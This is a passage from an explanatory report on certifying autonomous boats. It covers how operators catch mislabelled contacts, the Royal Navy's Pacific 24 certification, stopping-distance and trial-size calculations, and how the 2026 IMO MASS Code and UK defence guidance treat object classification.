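Operators who keep seeing correct labels gradually learn not to check them. If one label in 1,000 is wrong and an operator checks 300 in a shift, the operator will encounter an error only about once every three shifts.

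RBAT distinguishes active supervision, in which the operator watches continuously, from passive supervision, in which the operator waits for an alarm. Passive supervision offers almost no protection against a confident wrong label, because the software won't raise an alarm unless a separate system first detects a disagreement with that label.

An operator actively supervising three vessels with 20 contacts each, at five seconds per contact, needs five minutes to check them all. That is fast enough for a yacht 18 minutes away but too slow for a helicopter that arrives in 2.3 minutes. Kvinnesland and colleagues raise the related problem that a safety measure requiring an operator's full attention may no longer count if a second vessel needs attention at the same time.

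Better displays can help. The operator could see the camera picture before the label, or classify a sample of contacts without seeing the software's answer. Contacts that the software has discarded as airborne should stay on the screen so that the operator can correct the label if it is wrong.

Developers can also measure how often operators catch wrong labels by inserting some during simulated watches. If operators catch all of 59 independent errors, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that they catch at least 95% of similar errors. The result will probably be too favourable because people look more carefully when they know they are being tested, so the trials should include long periods in which every label is correct.

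## Certifying a Royal Navy boat, and the international code

A safety argument has to persuade the authority that issues the vessel's certificate. In October 2023 the Royal Navy obtained a certificate to run a small boat with nobody aboard, for experiments in limited areas. Baker and Balfour describe the process from the project's side in *Certifying for Operate Safely*. Balfour is a naval architect at NavyX, the Royal Navy unit that ran the project, and Baker previously supported it. They found that the certifying authority had set goals for the boat but had not fully defined what would meet them. The international code for autonomous ships, adopted in 2026, leaves much the same gap for classifying contacts.

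### What the certificate allowed

The boat is a Pacific 24, a fast rigid inflatable that Royal Navy ships carry, and it is fitted with an autonomy package. The Naval Authority Technical Group certified it to Degree 3 on a four-step scale that the IMO drew up before it wrote its code. Degree 1 is a crewed ship with automated processes, Degree 2 is remote control with seafarers aboard, Degree 3 is remote control with no seafarers aboard, and Degree 4 is full autonomy. The boat could therefore run autonomous software in experiments, but it was not certified as fully autonomous.

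Although the boat was designed to run without a crew, the operating procedures for Degree 2 required two people aboard. One was there to operate the boat and press the emergency stop, and the other was there in case the first was injured or fell overboard.

### Who had to argue what

The UK Ministry of Defence splits a vessel's safety argument in two. The platform authority, which is responsible for the vessel's engineering, argues that the vessel is "Safe to Operate". The Royal Navy argues that its people will "Operate Safely". On a crewed boat, the coxswain recognises a yacht and gives way to it, so this task falls under the Navy's argument. It is less clear which argument covers the task when software does it.

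At Degrees 1 and 2, the Royal Navy was responsible for the risk to third parties, meaning people unconnected with the boat. At Degree 3, the certifiers asked the platform authority to take on that responsibility. Baker and Balfour object that the platform authority could supply a dependable emergency stop but could not ensure that an operator used it in time. They propose that the platform authority show that the boat behaves predictably and gives its operators enough information or adequate fail-safes. The Royal Navy would remain responsible for any harm.

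This is a sensible division, but it works for classification errors only if the operator has a camera picture to check the label against.

### The hazard log, the restricted area and the emergency stop

The team recorded the boat's risks in a hazard log. To compile one, a panel of specialists lists the events that could cause harm and traces each from its cause, through the hazard, to the possible accidents. For example, software might label a yacht as a motor boat (the cause), so that the autonomous boat holds its course when it should give way (the hazard) and there is a collision (the accident). The panel grades each accident, and the team has to reduce the risk until it is as low as reasonably practicable.

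The panel had to consider the hazards separately for each degree of autonomy. With nobody aboard, a collision could hurt only third parties. Baker and Balfour write that nobody had scrutinised this risk for crewed operations.

The paper argues that design can reduce the risk to third parties only so far, and that reducing it further depends on operating in a safe space, using controlled areas and a geofence, a boundary that the autonomous system must not cross. The emergency stop turns off the boat's automation when the operator commands it or when the radio link fails.

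Neither the geofence nor the emergency stop requires the software to recognise anything, so both still work when the classifier is wrong. But a geofence does not keep a kayak out, so the operator has to keep the area clear. The emergency stop triggers automatically when the link is lost, but not when a contact is mislabelled, so the operator has to notice the error. A stopped boat also can't move out of another vessel's way, which was part of the problem on Lake Erie.

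### A class certificate without identification distances

The Pacific 24 needed a certificate for unmanned marine systems from Lloyd's Register, as well as an ordinary workboat certificate. Lloyd's Register is a class society, an organisation that writes technical rules for ships and checks that ships meet them. According to Baker and Balfour, its certificate deals mainly with basic functions, such as whether the boat starts and stops on command. It does not cover the boat's stopping distance or how far away it can positively identify an object. They write that many naval certifiers would therefore not accept it as significant evidence.

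The two distances belong together. Suppose a boat moving at speed v meets another vessel head-on at speed w. If the boat needs a time T to identify the vessel and react, then slows at a constant rate a, and has to stop with a margin m to spare, it must detect the vessel at a distance of at least

D = (v + w)T + v²/2a + wv/a + m

The first term is the distance the two vessels close before the boat starts to slow. The second is the boat's stopping distance, and the third is how far the other vessel travels while the boat is stopping. This example uses illustrative values: a reaction time of 10 seconds, a deceleration of 1.2 metres per second squared, a margin of 50 metres and a yacht approaching at 6 knots. The boat needs about 370 metres at 30 knots, but only about 160 at 10 knots. A classifier that is reliable out to 250 metres would therefore be adequate at 10 knots but dangerous at 30.

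### Trials without pass criteria

NavyX's trial plan set out manoeuvres and criteria for success, but the regulators who came to watch had no specific criteria for deciding whether the boat was safe. Baker and Balfour compare such a demonstration to an exam, except that an exam has fixed objectives.

They add that a small boat is cheap enough to test repeatedly until the certifying body is satisfied. This can make a poor system look good unless the regulators also count the failures and decide beforehand how many they will accept. A boat with a 50% chance of passing any one demonstration has an 88% chance of passing at least one of three.

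For large vessels, where repeated trials cost too much, Baker and Balfour propose running hundreds or thousands of simulated trials before a demonstration at sea. They accept that simulation cannot replace live trials.

### Are autonomous boats held to a higher standard?

Baker and Balfour argue that certifiers demand far more evidence from an autonomous boat than from a crewed one because they do not trust it. A Type 23 frigate can carry more than 120 people at over 20 knots, in any sea state, on general military operations, whereas the Pacific 24 may operate uncrewed only in a set area and only to experiment with autonomous systems. Baker and Balfour also cite research suggesting that people who supervise a machine lose practice and become complacent, so requiring a supervisor may add risk.

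The frigate is a poor comparison because its certificate assumes a trained crew whose performance the Royal Navy assesses separately. Baker and Balfour ask how to assess a machine that replaces that crew. The same Pacific 24 with a coxswain would be a better comparison, but Baker and Balfour give no figures for how well coxswains identify other craft.

There are good reasons to ask for more evidence from software than from a person, because its failures are less familiar. Someone who can recognise a yacht at noon can usually recognise one at dusk, but the best entry in the image competition described earlier lost more than half its score on moving obstacles at night. Several boats running the same software can also repeat the same mistake.

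The risk to third parties is another reason. Baker and Balfour suggest that authorities could accept more risk to an experimental boat because nobody is aboard. That argument is persuasive in a closed area, where the boat may be the only thing at risk, but it does not justify the risk to a kayaker outside the area, who has not agreed to take part in the experiment.

Autonomous boats also have little operating history, as Baker and Balfour concede. They describe the knowledge behind the rules as mostly theoretical and experimental. A certifier can therefore require the same level of safety from crewed and autonomous boats but need more new evidence for the autonomous ones. By the earlier calculation for sea trials, showing that a boat mishandles fewer than 1 encounter in 100 takes 299 encounters without a failure. If experience with similar crewed boats counts as 250 of those encounters, a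 crewed boat needs only 49 more, while an autonomous boat with new software needs all 299.

Baker and Balfour's complaint about undefined criteria is stronger than their complaint about high ones. Nobody can tell whether a standard without numbers is higher than the standard for crewed boats. Certifiers could settle the question by testing coxswains and software in the same trial. If coxswains typically identified yachts at 800 metres and the certifiers required the software to do so at 1,500, the certifiers would have to justify the difference.

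### The international code: adopted, but voluntary

IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (the MASS Code) at its session of 13 to 22 May 2026. The adopting resolution invites governments to give effect to the code from 1 July 2026. The US Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026) says the code "entered into force" on that date but is non-mandatory, so no government has to apply it.

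The code applies to cargo ships covered by SOLAS, the main international safety convention. These are generally ships of at least 500 gross tonnage on international voyages. The code excludes high-speed cargo craft, warships and government ships on non-commercial service, so it does not cover the Pacific 24, the US Navy's vessels or NOAA's craft on Lake Erie. IMO invites governments to apply the code, as far as practicable, to autonomous ships of less than 500 gross tonnage.

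The timetable for a mandatory version, in IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), is:

| Date | Planned step |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | Develop a framework for an "experience-building phase", to learn from use of the voluntary code |
| 2028 | Develop the mandatory code |
| By 1 July 2030 | Adopt it |
| 1 January 2032 | Bring it into force |

According to the IMO committee's report, several delegations called the timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force. The working group acknowledged that 2032 was ambitious but kept it. The group had run out of time in May to discuss the experience-building phase.

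The target date for a mandatory code has already slipped by about four years, which supports the doubters. In August 2024 the Ministry of Defence's *DSA03-DMR Guide to Regulation of Maritime Autonomous Systems* (2024) still gave 2028 as the expected date.

The experience-building phase could supply some of the operating history that autonomous ships lack. IMO plans a standard reporting template and a shared database. If the template covered encounters, wrong labels and the distances at which ships identified contacts, regulators would have a basis for setting numerical limits by 2030. Accident reports alone would be much less useful, because most classification errors do not cause accidents.

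### What the code requires of perception

The code requires ships to comply with the COLREGs, including the look-out duty in Rule 5, and has no separate rule on look-out. It allows remote operators to keep a safe watch without being aboard, which supports the view that a look-out need not be physically present, although a voluntary code cannot change the COLREGs.

Under the code, an autonomous navigation system should "maintain adequate situational awareness", which is defined to include perceiving the surroundings, comprehending their meaning and projecting their future status. Telling a yacht from a motor boat plausibly falls under comprehension, but the code does not specifically require the system to classify objects. It does not mention aircraft or other airborne objects, and it sets no numerical limit for missed, false or misclassified contacts.

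Some of its general requirements still apply to these errors. Action to avoid a collision should not create another situation with intolerable risk to the ship, other ships or the marine environment. This would cover the vessel in the earlier safety argument that turned into a ferry's path in response to a helicopter. The risk assessment should also consider systemic hazards, such as having no rule for aircraft, but as with RBAT, developers have to think of aircraft themselves.

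Under the code, the submitter, usually the builder or owner, agrees evaluation criteria with the flag state, the country where the ship is registered. The benchmark is the safety "expected of a conventional ship". By the end of the preliminary design stage, the design should be clear enough to set performance criteria that tests can verify. If the Pacific 24's certifiers had followed this order, they would have had pass criteria before the demonstration. The testing plan should consider incorrect and unexpected inputs, which could include an aircraft's AIS message. Tests can include simulation, but it should not replace full-scale tests.

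The main argument for leaving out numerical limits is that ships, waters and sensors differ, and a limit chosen now could be wrong for all of them. But without a limit, two flag states could accept very different error rates. Some delegations told IMO that many developing countries lack the technical expertise to oversee such ships, and these countries would find it hardest to negotiate criteria case by case. One safeguard in the code is that a ship's certificate lapses if the ship changes flag, and the new flag state must be fully satisfied before issuing another.

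The code also relies on people as a backup. Crew and remote operators should always be ready to take over autonomous functions, and a human master remains responsible. *MASS Momentum* (Kei, 2026), by a vice president of the class society ABS, describes the same shift across the industry, away from fully unmanned ships and towards supervised ones. This makes it more important to also test whether operators can notice a wrong label.

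### How UK defence guidance compares

The Ministry of Defence's guide starts from a similar principle of equivalence, under which an autonomous vessel should comply with the existing rules for a vessel of comparable size and use. But the guide calls for more evidence as autonomy increases and as the vessel operates further from its controller. Baker and Balfour question this practice of asking for different amounts of evidence under the same rules.

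The guide is more specific than the international code about some risks, listing a vessel's length, speed, displacement, appearance to other mariners and potential for interaction with third parties. It also calls for checks on the integrity of the software in control systems and sensors, including the sensors' outputs. A contact's class is arguably such an output, so a certifier could use this provision to ask for evidence about classification.

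The Lloyd's Register certificate, as Baker and Balfour describe it, is the narrowest of the three. It can show that a boat stops on command, whereas the code and the defence guide both require some account of how the vessel perceives its surroundings. Class societies may still set the detailed criteria, because the international code allows a flag state to delegate certification to a recognised organisation. Baker and Balfour want class rules to state minimum identification and separation distances, with different rules for a workboat and a 300-metre container ship.

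### What a classification test would have to specify

A usable test must specify the objects to be recognised, a distance for each, the conditions in which the test applies and the errors it permits. The table gives an illustrative test for a small, fast boat. The last column gives the number of error-free encounters needed to show, again with 95% confidence, that the boat stays within the permitted errors.

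| Object | Distance | Error that counts | Permitted rate | Encounters needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht under sail | 1,800 m | Labelled power-driven | Below 1 in 50 | 149 |
| Kayak | 400 m | Missed | Below 1 in 100 | 299 |
| Floating container, not on the class list | 400 m | Missed | Below 1 in 50 | 149 |
| Hovering helicopter | 1,800 m | Labelled a vessel | Below 1 in 20 | 59 |
| Seaplane on the water | 900 m | Discarded as airborne | Below 1 in 100 | 299 |

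The limits differ because the errors have different consequences. Mistaking a helicopter for a vessel usually causes an unnecessary manoeuvre, while missing a kayak could kill somebody. The 400-metre distances come from the stopping calculation at 30 knots, plus a small margin. The distance for the yacht is longer because the boat has to give way early, and a last-moment emergency stop would not satisfy the COLREGs.

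These tests add up to 955 encounters in one set of conditions. Repeating them in clear daylight, in rain and in low sun would take 2,865 encounters. A certifier could reduce the work by approving the boat only for clear daylight. Under the international code, a ship's record lists environmental limits of this kind, which may include visibility, sea state and whether it is day or night. The code's suggested wording for a traffic limit is "no more than 'X' ships within six nautical miles", with the number left open.

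The test also needs rules for scoring doubtful cases. If the boat labels a yacht "unknown" and slows down, the certifier might reasonably count that as a pass. The test also has to set a minimum time for which the correct label must last, because the label may change from "yacht" to "motor boat" and back. Testers have to identify each object independently of the software, preferably by using boats and aircraft of known type that carry position loggers.

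The test results apply only to the software version tested. Under the international code, a ship's operating concept should be re-evaluated after any software change, but an additional survey is due only after major repairs or modifications, such as updates that may affect a system's compatibility, security or stability. Retraining a classifier could leave all three unaffected and still change which objects it confuses, so the certificate would need to state which changes require a new test.
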